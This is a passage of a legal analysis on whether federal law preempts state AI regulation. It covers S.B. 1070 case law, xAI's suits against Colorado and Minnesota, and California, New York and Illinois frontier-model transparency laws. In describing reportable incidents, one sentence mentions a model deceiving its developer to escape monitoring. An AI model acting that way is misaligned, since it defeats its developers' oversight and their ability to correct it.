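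Wyeth also made an obstacle argument. The FDA approves a drug only if its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and Wyeth claimed that a jury should not redo that assessment. According to the Federalist Society, the Vermont Supreme Court had already called the federal requirements a floor, not a ceiling. The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected Wyeth's argument. Congress had long known about state suits over drugs and had not barred them, and the FDA had traditionally regarded them as a useful addition to its own work. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer suggested that the FDA might still displace state law by issuing specific regulations that made its labeling requirements a ceiling.

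*Wyeth* therefore makes it hard to argue that a federal agency displaces state law just by weighing risks and benefits. If the AI statute required the federal office to approve any model whose benefits outweighed its dangers, the state could answer that the FDA does much the same for drugs. The comparison is imperfect because Levine's suit left Phenergan on the market, while the state's ban would remove an approved model. A state duty to warn users about the model would be less likely to be preempted than the ban.

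In a third version of the AI statute, Congress directs the office to approve models on a fixed schedule so that hospitals and network defenders in every state can use them without delay. Wide availability is then an objective of the statute, as variety was in *Geier*, and a state ban on release would directly defeat it. The ban would probably be preempted even if the developer were free to change the model. The state could still require incident reports or warnings, since neither would keep the model from the people Congress wanted to have it.

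### When federal silence displaces state law

Challengers sometimes argue that a state law conflicts with Congress's choice to leave something unregulated. The main case on this argument is *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. ISLA Petroleum Corp.* (1988). Federal price controls on petroleum had expired in 1981. When Puerto Rico later limited profit margins on gasoline, oil companies argued that Congress had ended the controls because it wanted a free market. The Supreme Court ruled for Puerto Rico because no federal statute still in force required a free market, even if Congress had wanted one.

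In *Arizona*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted *ISLA* for the exception to this rule. A court may infer preemption where a comprehensive federal scheme "intentionally leaves a portion of the regulated field without ...". The challenger must therefore show that the scheme is still in force and that Congress left the gap on purpose. The majority found both in the challenge to Section 5(C).

Congress's refusal to pass an AI moratorium in 2025 does not meet this test, and neither would an expired AI statute. *ISLA* suggests that if a three-year federal AI law lapsed because Congress had come to dislike regulating AI, the states could resume regulating it.

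Cases are harder when a federal statute covers only part of a subject. Suppose the imaginary review applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the state's ban covers smaller models too. A threshold alone probably shows only that Congress did not want to spend federal effort on small models. The challenger would have a much better case if Congress had written that developers may release smaller models "without the approval of any authority".

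### A "minimally burdensome" federal standard

The December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, and Congress might put the same words into a statute. Challengers could then argue that every additional state duty is an obstacle because it adds to the burden.

Section 5(C) supports the best version of this argument. Congress would have considered what developers should have to do, chosen a short list of duties, and left out others as too burdensome. A state that added an audit requirement, for example, would pursue the federal goal of safety by a method Congress had rejected. The majority in *Arizona* treated that kind of conflict over method as an obstacle. The federal government had to rely partly on drafting history in that case, while the challenger here could cite the words "minimally burdensome", which would be in the statute itself. That would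 partly answer Justice Gorsuch's complaint in *Virginia Uranium* about purposes that Congress never enacted.

*Williamson* is the main difficulty for this argument. The Supreme Court observed that many federal safety rules, perhaps most, reflect some judgment about cost. If such a judgment barred states from requiring more, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum. Congress can decide that a duty isn't worth imposing nationally without deciding that no state may impose it. The challenger could point out that the car safety statute had a savings clause, which Breyer relied on, and that an AI statute might not have one, but this distinction between declining to impose a duty and forbidding states to impose it does not depend on the clause.

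The phrase "minimally burdensome" is also ambiguous. It could describe the total weight of regulation on a developer, or only the duties that Congress itself imposes. An AI safety statute would presumably have other purposes, including safety, so a court could not treat limiting burdens as the only one. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, the majority required implied preemption to rest on a statute's text and structure, so a general phrase in the opening section would probably not be enough to preempt state law.

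Section 5(C) also concerned a specific penalty that the majority had evidence Congress had considered and rejected. A challenger to a state AI law should look for similar evidence about the particular duty at issue. If the federal statute let developers choose between internal and outside audits, and explained that Congress wanted to compare the results, a state that required outside audits would have much the same problem as Geier. If Congress had left audits out simply because they were expensive, the state would be closer to the position of the Williamson family. Adding the phrase "minimally burdensome" to a federal statute that sets minimum standards for releasing models would therefore help the developer a little, but probably not enough to defeat the state's ban.

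### False statements to a federal agency

A state law that punishes companies for lying to a federal agency also risks preemption. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients who blamed their injuries on bone screws in their spines sued a consulting company that had helped the manufacturer get the screws through FDA review. They claimed that the consultant had deceived the agency. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted their claim. The FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and it needs discretion in using them. If companies also had to worry about juries in every state, they might overwhelm the agency with documents it did not want. The presumption against preemption did not apply, because states have not traditionally policed fraud against federal agencies.

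When it struck down Section 3, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Buckman* and older decisions that stopped states from punishing perjury in federal courts and from adding their own penalties for repeated violations of federal labor law. In each case the state tried to police someone's dealings with the federal government.

Suppose the developer in the example hides a bad test result from the federal office. A state law against deceiving that office would probably be preempted, even if the federal safety standards were only a minimum. The state would do better to punish false statements to its own officials, its residents or the developer's customers. The developer may well have told them and the federal office the same lie, but *Garcia* suggests that this overlap is not a problem by itself. The state should make sure it can prove its case without proving that the federal office was a victim.

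A state trying to be fair to developers could inadvertently risk preemption by making federal approval a complete defense to its ban "unless the developer obtained the approval by fraud". To apply that exception, a state court would have to decide whether the developer had deceived the federal office and perhaps whether the office would otherwise have rejected the model. In *Buckman*, the Supreme Court kept similar questions from state juries. The state could reduce the risk by treating federal approval as evidence that the developer acted reasonably, rather than as a complete defense.

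## Bringing or resisting the suit

The fifth step is to check whether the right party is suing at the right time, because a challenger with a good preemption argument can still lose on either ground. In *Arizona*, the Supreme Court refused to block the status checks in Section 2(B) because the state's courts had not yet interpreted the provision and might read it in a way that federal law allowed. For the same reason, a state with an ambiguous AI law can ask a federal court to wait until state courts have interpreted it. That argument will not help a state whose law conflicts with federal law under every reasonable reading, as Section 6 did.

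### What became of Section 2(B)

Judge Bolton let Section 2(B) take effect in September 2012. Civil rights groups continued their own case against S.B. 1070, *Valle del Sol v. Whiting*, and won an order blocking a part of the act that Bolton had not blocked in the federal government's suit. According to the ACLU of Arizona, that part made it unlawful, among other things, to encourage an unauthorized immigrant to come to the state, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2013.

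The groups had less success against the status checks. In September 2015 Bolton upheld Section 2(B) and dismissed six of their seven claims, according to Yuma News Now's *Settlement reached in SB 1070 lawsuit*. Both sides had appeals pending when they settled a year later. Under MALDEF's *Valle del Sol Joint Case Disposition* (2016), Arizona's attorney general would publish guidance for the police and the case would end. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order Approving Parties' Joint Case Disposition* also required the state to send the guidance to associations of sheriffs, police chiefs and police lawyers.

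That guidance, the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Advisory Model Policy for Law Enforcement Applying SB 1070* (2016), settles the point Justice Kennedy left open. Officers may not prolong a stop, detention or arrest just to check someone's immigration status, so they do not make a check that would take too long. They may also skip a check when they are too busy or when it might discourage a witness from cooperating, as long as they record the reason.

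The statute requires officers to determine a detainee's immigration status before release. In its guidance, the Arizona Attorney General's Office instead tells officers to make a reasonable attempt to check before release, but not to delay the release for an answer. The challengers got written limits close to the ones Kennedy had suggested, but only four years after the provision took effect. These limits are less secure than a court ruling, because an attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts and a later attorney general could replace it.

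In the ACLU's *Arizona Attorney General Issues Opinion Establishing Constitutional Standards*, the challengers noted that courts had by then blocked every criminal provision of S.B. 1070. Section 2(B), which sets rules for police officers and creates no crime, remained in effect.

### Who can sue

The United States can sue a state in federal court, as it did over S.B. 1070, and the state cannot claim immunity. But companies that rely on a federal suit take a risk, because a new administration may drop it. The Trump administration dropped the federal challenge to Texas's illegal-entry law, and the nonprofit groups that remained in the case turned out to lack standing.

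A company challenging a state law normally sues the official who enforces it, since states are generally immune from private suits. Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's 2024 AI Act, so xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser. A law that only private citizens can enforce is harder to block in advance because a court may have no official to restrain. Texas designed its 2021 abortion law this way and largely defeated an early challenge.

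The company must also show that the law threatens it. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that it could sue without first breaking the law. Its model Grok was arguably a "high-risk" system under the act, since people could use it to screen résumés or process mortgages. The act allowed penalties of $20,000 per violation, and Weiser had not promised to refrain from enforcing it against xAI.

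*Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) also limits preemption claims. Idaho companies that cared for people with disabilities alleged that the state paid them less than the federal Medicaid statute required. They argued that the Supremacy Clause itself gave them a right to sue. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4. Justice Scalia wrote that the Clause determines which law prevails when state and federal law clash, but not who may sue. Courts' power to stop state officials from violating federal law comes from a long judicial tradition of granting injunctions, and Congress can restrict that power.

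The Court inferred from two features of the Medicaid statute, taken together, that Congress did not want private parties to enforce its payment requirement in court. The statute let a federal official withhold Medicaid money from the state as a remedy. Its standard was also hard for judges to apply, because payments had to be "consistent with efficiency, economy, and quality of care".

*Armstrong* should not be an obstacle for most AI companies. Scalia confirmed that a court may still protect someone who claims that federal law shields them from state regulation, and a developer facing a state fine is in that position. The Idaho companies, by contrast, wanted the state to pay them more. But a future AI statute could create the same obstacle if it set a vague national standard and left enforcement entirely to the Commerce Department. Whether a private suit can proceed may therefore depend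 on how Congress meant the statute to be enforced, as well as on what it says about state law.

A company can also wait for the state to act and then raise preemption as a defense. *Armstrong* does not prevent this, and by then the state will have had to commit to an interpretation of its law. But penalties may accumulate while the company waits. Once the state has begun an enforcement case in its own courts, a federal court will usually decline to interrupt it, so the company may have to argue preemption before state judges.

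### Getting a preliminary injunction

Because a lawsuit can last for years, the ruling on a preliminary injunction often matters most. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The first four steps of the preemption test bear mainly on the likelihood of winning, so a challenger with a strong case on those steps can still fail to meet the other three requirements.

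Harm is irreparable if a later court order, usually for money, cannot put it right. The Supreme Court found such harm in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), a preemption case about state rules on advertising air fares. The airlines could disobey the rules and risk enormous liability, or obey them and bear the cost during the case. Many AI developers could say they face the same choice, particularly since a state's immunity generally prevents a company from recovering its compliance costs afterwards.

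But xAI failed on this point in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification" tools from 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later, nearly three months after the governor had signed the law. The judge refused because he thought a company facing immediate harm would have moved faster. On 4 September he also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay and the lack of irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found without hesitation that the balance of hardships favored the state. xAI appealed the same day.

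The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so the ruling is not evidence that the ban is valid. It does show how little time there can be to bring a pre-enforcement challenge. The federal government sued over Section 2(B) before anyone knew what it required, and xAI came to court in Minnesota when there was hardly time to hold a hearing.

Even a successful challenger may win protection only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. xAI asked the Colorado court to stop enforcement only "against xAI". Other developers would have had to bring their own suits, comply, or hope that the state would not enforce the law against them.

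### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI gave itself more time in Colorado. It sued on 9 April 2026, almost twelve weeks before Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on 30 June. The act required developers and deployers, the businesses that use AI systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

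xAI made four constitutional claims:

- **Free speech.** The act would make xAI change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on race and fairness, and would compel the company to make disclosures.
- **Interstate commerce.** The act applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, although xAI had no office in the state. xAI also said the burdens outweighed any local benefit.
- **Vagueness.** The act did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination".
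- **Equal protection.** The diversity exemption favored some kinds of discrimination over others.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department made only equal protection claims. It argued that the act forced companies to discriminate, because a developer worried about unequal results would adjust its model with race and sex in mind. It also argued that the act's diversity exemption authorized intentional discrimination.

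Colorado was reluctant to defend the act. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and Weiser had called it "really problematic". Weiser, xAI and the department jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might soon change the law. Magistrate Judge Chung agreed on 27 April. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the order ruled out penalties for conduct up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a narrower agreement not to enforce the act against xAI. Other companies would have been wise to read the order before relying on the pause.

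Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Developers must give documentation to deployers, and deployers must notify consumers and disclose more after an unfavorable decision (summarized in Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). Consumers may also ask to correct inaccurate personal data (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules before then.

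The court's order had given xAI 28 days after final rules or a replacement law to file any new motion or amended complaint. In October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the suit as still pending. A claim against a repealed law usually becomes moot, leaving the court nothing to decide, unless the replacement harms the challenger in much the same way. xAI might still object to compelled disclosures or to the new act's reach beyond Colorado. The department would probably have to revise its claims more than xAI would, because it had challenged the old act's duty to prevent discrimination and its diversity exemption.

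### The missing preemption claim

Neither xAI nor the Justice Department pleaded preemption, which is easy to miss because lawyers also use the word loosely. Cooper and colleagues, for example, wrote that the intervention might signal an effort to "preempt state AI laws through litigation". But a court that struck down SB 24-205 on equal protection grounds would have been applying a constitutional limit on every state, not an act of Congress that displaced the state law.

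The omission is some evidence that no good preemption claim was available. xAI had every reason to use its best arguments, and the December 2025 order had directed the department to look for preemption claims. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* predicted that the federal strategy would rely almost entirely on implied preemption and constitutional theories, many of them fragile or untested, but the department left implied preemption out of its first case.

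Inferring much more than that would be a mistake. The department entered the case under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the attorney general join private suits over equal protection, so it naturally limited its complaint to equal protection. The Federal Trade Commission had also not yet published its theory that some state laws force developers to deceive their customers. The department could still plead preemption in its own suit, and no court has rejected such a claim against Colorado.

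xAI's Minnesota suit raises only free speech, so it will not test preemption either. xAI has also challenged a California law on disclosing training data. A trial court refused to block that law, and an appeal was pending in April, according to Cooper and colleagues.

A preemption claim succeeded against a different California law, which required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, including deepfakes. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal trial judge ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act preempted the law. Section 230 generally prevents states from holding a website liable as the publisher of what its users post, and it expressly overrides inconsistent state law. The platforms could therefore rely on a federal statute with a preemption clause that covered the dispute, which challengers to most state AI laws lack. An AI developer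 would have more trouble using Section 230, because it protects companies from liability for other people's content, and a chatbot's answer is arguably the developer's own.

### How much of the statute falls

Even if a challenger defeats one provision of a state statute, the rest may stay in force. State law determines whether the remaining provisions survive, even in federal court. Courts usually ask whether those provisions can work on their own and whether the legislature would have wanted them without the invalid one. A severability clause helps answer the second question but does not always settle it.

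S.B. 1070 was fairly easy to divide because its provisions dealt with separate matters. Police can check a person's immigration status whether or not the state also punishes unauthorized work. In *Murphy*, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down the whole sports-betting statute because it thought Congress would not have wanted the remaining provisions without the ban on state authorization.

SB 24-205 would have been harder to divide than S.B. 1070. xAI argued that nearly all of the act's main requirements depended on its definition of algorithmic discrimination. If a court had found that definition invalid, the requirements for risk policies, impact assessments and many of the disclosures would have had little content left. But a court that objected only to the diversity exemption could have removed it and left the duty of care in place. xAI would then have won a claim but still had to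 comply with the rest of the act, and developers would have had one fewer exemption. A challenger should work out in advance what would remain of the law after each possible win.

### What a drafter can do

Clear definitions make a law easier to defend. They help the state answer a claim that the law is vague, and they let a court compare the state's duties with federal law without guessing. Byte Back (2026) reports that Colorado's draft rules set detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as "meaningful human review". Definitions also need to fit the law's purpose. If a precise definition openly conflicts with a federal rule, the state can't argue that the law is ambiguous.

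A severability clause is worth including, but the structure of the law matters more. If a state wants both incident reports and outside audits, it can put them in separate sections with their own definitions and penalties, so that neither depends on the other. A drafter can test this by deleting each section in turn and checking whether the rest still makes sense.

Deferring to federal standards can prevent some conflicts. A state might accept a report that a developer has filed with a federal agency, or suspend a state duty when a federal rule makes it impossible to comply with. Arizona's guidance on Section 2(B) leaves every decision about a person's immigration status to the federal government. Such deference does not help where federal law occupies the field.

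Published guidance can narrow a law that seems too broad, but its effect depends on its legal force. Colorado said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement neither binds the attorney general nor defines those violations. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules or, failing that, the enforcement policy written into the rules with a chance to correct mistakes. The Chamber is right about the legal point, though businesses naturally prefer more time, and EPIC, a privacy group, joined consumer advocates in asking for stronger rules. A limit in the statute or a binding rule gives a court firm text to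 interpret, while an official's promise of restraint may end when that official leaves office.

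## Applying the tests to frontier-model transparency laws

California, New York and Illinois all let developers satisfy some state duties by meeting a federal standard, a form of deference a careful drafter would include. The three laws are similar enough to judge together, one duty at a time.

### What the three laws require

California acted first when Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which also gives the signing date. In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom offered the law as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

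New York passed its own law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), in 2025, then replaced the text in March 2026 with one much closer to California's. Illinois was the third state, with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes all three laws as using the same template.

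The laws cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek the main fines only from large developers, even if a smaller one illegally hides an incident.

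A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework in the statutes. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and decides whether to release a model. When the company releases a model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

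None of the laws dictates which precautions a plan must contain. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Letting companies choose their precautions also makes a conflict with federal law less likely. If Congress required a precaution that contradicted a company's plan, the company could change the plan and publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

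The reporting duty is narrower than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

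| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
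| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Mandatory outside audit | None | None | Annual |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
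| Duties a federal standard can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Potentially the whole act |

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

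### Meeting a state duty through a federal standard

The federal option works similarly in each state. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats the developer as complying for as long as it does so. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls these provisions a possible "safety valve" that weakens the case for implied preemption.

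The state options to comply through a federal standard weaken the argument for preemption, but less than they might seem to. New York could not readily treat a 15-day federal deadline as equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline, so its option would be unavailable just where the two deadlines differ. California could accept the same federal rule without difficulty. Illinois offers the most generous exemption but sets the hardest conditions, because the federal standard must also require independent audits. If Congress required incident reports but not audits, an Illinois developer could not use the option even for its incident reports.

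California also went further in SB 53, which gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency and does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The preemption clause mostly repeats what the Constitution already requires, but the clause on federal contracts adds a limit, because an ordinary contract would not normally displace a state statute. Similarly, a federal guidance document usually has no preemptive force, but the states are willing to let developers follow one.

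### The duties in three federal situations

The first situation is the present one, in which no federal statute covers frontier-model safety.

For the second, suppose Congress requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days. The department can fine developers that do not comply. The statute does not mention state law, audits or whistleblowers, and its rules are not complete enough to occupy the field.

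For the third, suppose Congress follows the June 2026 House draft, which would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but preserve state laws on what happens upon or after deployment.

In the table, "high" confidence means a contrary ruling would be surprising, "medium" means the losing side would have a respectable argument, and "low" means either side could win. The results concern preemption only, so a duty that is not preempted could still face a free-speech or commerce clause challenge.

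| State duty | No federal statute, as now | Federal disclosure statute, silent on state law | Federal bar on state rules about development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Survives. No federal law covers such plans. High | Probably survives. One plan can satisfy both governments. Medium | Uncertain. Publishing is not developing, but the plan describes work done before release. Low |
| Follow the plan | Survives. No federal law stops a company from keeping its commitments. High | Probably survives, unless Congress deliberately rejected such a duty. Medium | Probably falls. It governs testing and the decision to release. Medium |
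| Publish a report on each new model | Survives. Accurate disclosure does not conflict with the federal ban on deception. High | Probably survives. The company can add the state's items to its federal disclosures. Medium | Probably survives. The duty arises when the company deploys the model. Medium |
| Report serious incidents | Survives. There is no federal deadline to conflict with. High | Probably survives. Meeting the shorter deadline satisfies both laws. Medium | Probably survives for incidents after release but not for those during training. Medium |
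| Send summaries of internal-use risks | Survives. The federal security interest is real, but no statute gives it preemptive force here. High | Probably survives. The summaries are confidential and do not delay federal action. Medium | Uncertain. The result depends on whether internal use counts as deployment. Low |
| Protect whistleblowers | Survives. States have long regulated employment. High | Survives. Employees' reports would help enforce the federal duties too. High | Probably survives. The rule concerns the treatment of staff, though it covers only frontier developers. Medium |
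| Register and pay fees (New York, Illinois) | Survives. No federal license gives developers a right to operate without registering. High | Probably survives. The acts do not let the state reject a developer because its models seem unsafe. Medium | Probably survives as a condition of deploying a model but not of developing one. Medium |
| Undergo an annual audit (Illinois) | Survives. Congress has made no choice about audits. High | Uncertain. The result depends on why Congress left audits out. Low | Probably falls. The audit mainly checks compliance with the plan. Medium |
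| Make no false statements about risk | Survives. States have long punished deception. High | Probably survives, except for claims that depend on fraud against the federal agency. Medium | Probably survives. A misleading statement is not model development. Medium |

#### No federal statute

At present, a challenge to these state laws fails every test at the first step, because the challenger must name a federal law and cannot. A narrow conflict could still arise over classified information. The federal testing framework relies on classified tests, and a developer might use their results in its own risk assessments. The state laws let companies redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, so publishing a report should not force a company to reveal classified information.

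That right to redact does not clearly extend to confidential incident reports, because the statutes grant it for documents a developer publishes. But a developer only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, and describe it in a short, plain statement, which it can probably do without disclosing a classified result. If it could not, federal secrecy law would displace the state duty to report that information, but the developer would still have to report the rest.

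New York's act also illustrates the fifth step, on timing. Registration is already open, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). By early December, a developer seeking to block the act in court before 1 January had less than four weeks. After xAI's experience in Minnesota, such a developer should expect the judge to ask why it had waited since March.

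The developer would probably have to sue two officials. The attorney general seeks the million-dollar fines, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register. The office may also add reporting requirements by regulation. A challenge to requirements it has not yet written would probably be too early, for much the same reason that the challenge to Arizona's Section 2(B) was.

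#### A disclosure statute that is silent on state law

The results are less certain if Congress passes a disclosure statute without mentioning state law. Most state duties would probably survive if Congress had not occupied the field. If it had, as it did with alien registration, the state duties to publish a plan and report incidents would be preempted. The whistleblower rules would be safer because they concern employment, although a challenger could try to define the field broadly enough to include them.

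#### A bar on state rules about development

A bar on state rules about AI development would be awkward to apply to these statutes. New York, for example, forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without registering. A court could strike "develop" and enforce the rest, but few developers would benefit, because nearly all of them eventually deploy their models and would then have to register anyway.

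The safety plan would be harder to separate from the duty to follow it. If a court displaced only that duty, a developer would still have to publish a truthful description of its practices, and would break state law by falsely claiming to follow them. The states would keep much of what they want. A developer could respond that the plan is useful mainly because it controls what happens before release, and that a state should not be able to keep half of a displaced rule.

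The FRONTIER Act would remove some of this uncertainty because its preemption clause names transparency about catastrophic risks, audits and incident reporting. The clause would probably displace most of the duties in the table. The whistleblower rules would be most likely to survive, since the clause does not mention employment. If Congress enacted a federal statute, the last column of the table would need to be revised to reflect its wording.

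### The nearest Arizona provisions

The four provisions of S.B. 1070 are useful comparisons because each illustrates a different relationship between state and federal law, although none exactly matches a duty imposed by an AI law.

#### State penalties for breaking a federal duty

The option to follow a federal standard is the closest parallel to Section 3, which made it a state crime to violate the federal registration rules. Section 3 drew more votes against it than any other provision in *Arizona*. The states meant this option to reduce conflict, but once a developer chooses a designated federal standard, failing to meet it also violates state law. In California, a large developer could then owe up to $1 million for missing a federal deadline.

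The comparison fails in two respects. Congress has not occupied the field of AI safety reporting, and the developer, unlike noncitizens in Arizona, chooses the federal standard and can later withdraw that choice.

If Congress occupied the field, a company's consent would be a weak defense, because a company cannot give a state power that Congress has taken away. Even if Congress did not occupy the field, *Buckman* could bar some state lawsuits. If the federal standard required reports to the Commerce Department, a state lawsuit over a false or missing report would punish the company for how it dealt with a federal agency.

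New York partly avoids this by requiring a developer that uses the federal option to send the state a copy of each report. The attorney general could sue over a missing copy without asking whether the company had wronged the federal government. If a developer persuaded a court to strike down the federal option, the severability clauses in the California and New York acts would probably leave the ordinary state deadlines in place, so the developer could lose the easier way to comply.

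#### Duties that Congress declined to impose

Most of the other state duties resemble Section 5(C), which punished unauthorized work after Congress had chosen not to make it a crime. These duties include publishing and following a safety plan, reporting on new models, registering, protecting whistleblowers and hiring auditors. Each adds something that federal law does not now require.

The comparison fails today because Congress has not enacted a scheme that omits these duties. If it passes the disclosure statute in the example, the Illinois audit would be the duty most vulnerable to preemption, and the result would depend on whether Congress left audits out to preserve developers' choice or only to save the Commerce Department money. The Illinois law would not defeat the second purpose, because developers pay for the audits. Even if Congress wanted to preserve a choice, the audit would differ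 from the Section 5(C) crime because it is a civil duty for the same companies that the federal statute would regulate.

Whistleblower protection is weaker evidence of a conflict. If Congress leaves such protection out of an AI statute, it may expect state employment law to provide it. SB 53 also protects reports to federal authorities, so a developer would have trouble showing that the state had frustrated a federal disclosure scheme by protecting people who use it.

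#### State officials doing a federal agency's work

Section 6 of Arizona's law let the state's police make arrests that Congress had largely left to federal officers. The closest parallels in the AI laws are the duties that involve state officials in judging catastrophic risk. New York's new office reviews incident reports and receives summaries of internal risk assessments. In California the Office of Emergency Services does this work, and in Illinois an emergency management agency and the attorney general share it.

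These officials receive information, such as a confidential summary every three months, but the statutes do not let them test a model themselves or block its release because they think it too dangerous. No federal officer has statutory powers that they exceed. The comparison would be stronger if Congress gave a federal agency discretion to decide which models need investigation and a state then began ordering its own tests.

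New York's power to write further regulations could bring the state closer to intruding on a future federal agency's work. The act lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information about what follows a critical safety incident. Requiring the developer to report what it had done to prevent a repeat would be much like the existing duties. But a rule that the developer must get state approval before restarting the model would give the office a power that the act does not clearly grant, and might interfere with the federal agency's work.

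#### Sharing information with the federal government

The most favorable comparison for the states is Section 2(B), which required Arizona's police to exchange information with federal officials, as Congress had encouraged. SB 53 and the Illinois act let state officials pass incident reports to the federal government. New York lets its office send reports to other government bodies at its discretion. Federal officials who receive a report of a dangerous incident remain free to decide how to respond, just as they kept control of removal decisions under Section 2(B).

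But Congress had ordered ICE to answer state inquiries about immigration status, and no similar statute invites states to send in reports about AI. Arizona was also asking for records the federal government already had, whereas the AI laws require companies to create reports that the government might never have seen. *Arizona* therefore supports states sharing reports with the federal government more clearly than it supports requiring companies to write them.

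States may also want to share the reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they exchange confidential frontier-safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. This seems lawful under current federal law. It would be riskier if a future statute kept incident reports secret within one federal agency, because a developer could argue that every state with access was another place that might leak the information.

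### Two deadlines that a developer can meet

A state incident-reporting law can pass the impossibility test and still face an obstacle claim. Suppose engineers at a large developer learn at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone was injured after the company lost control of a frontier model. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. The imaginary federal statute is in force and gives the company 15 days to tell the Commerce Department.

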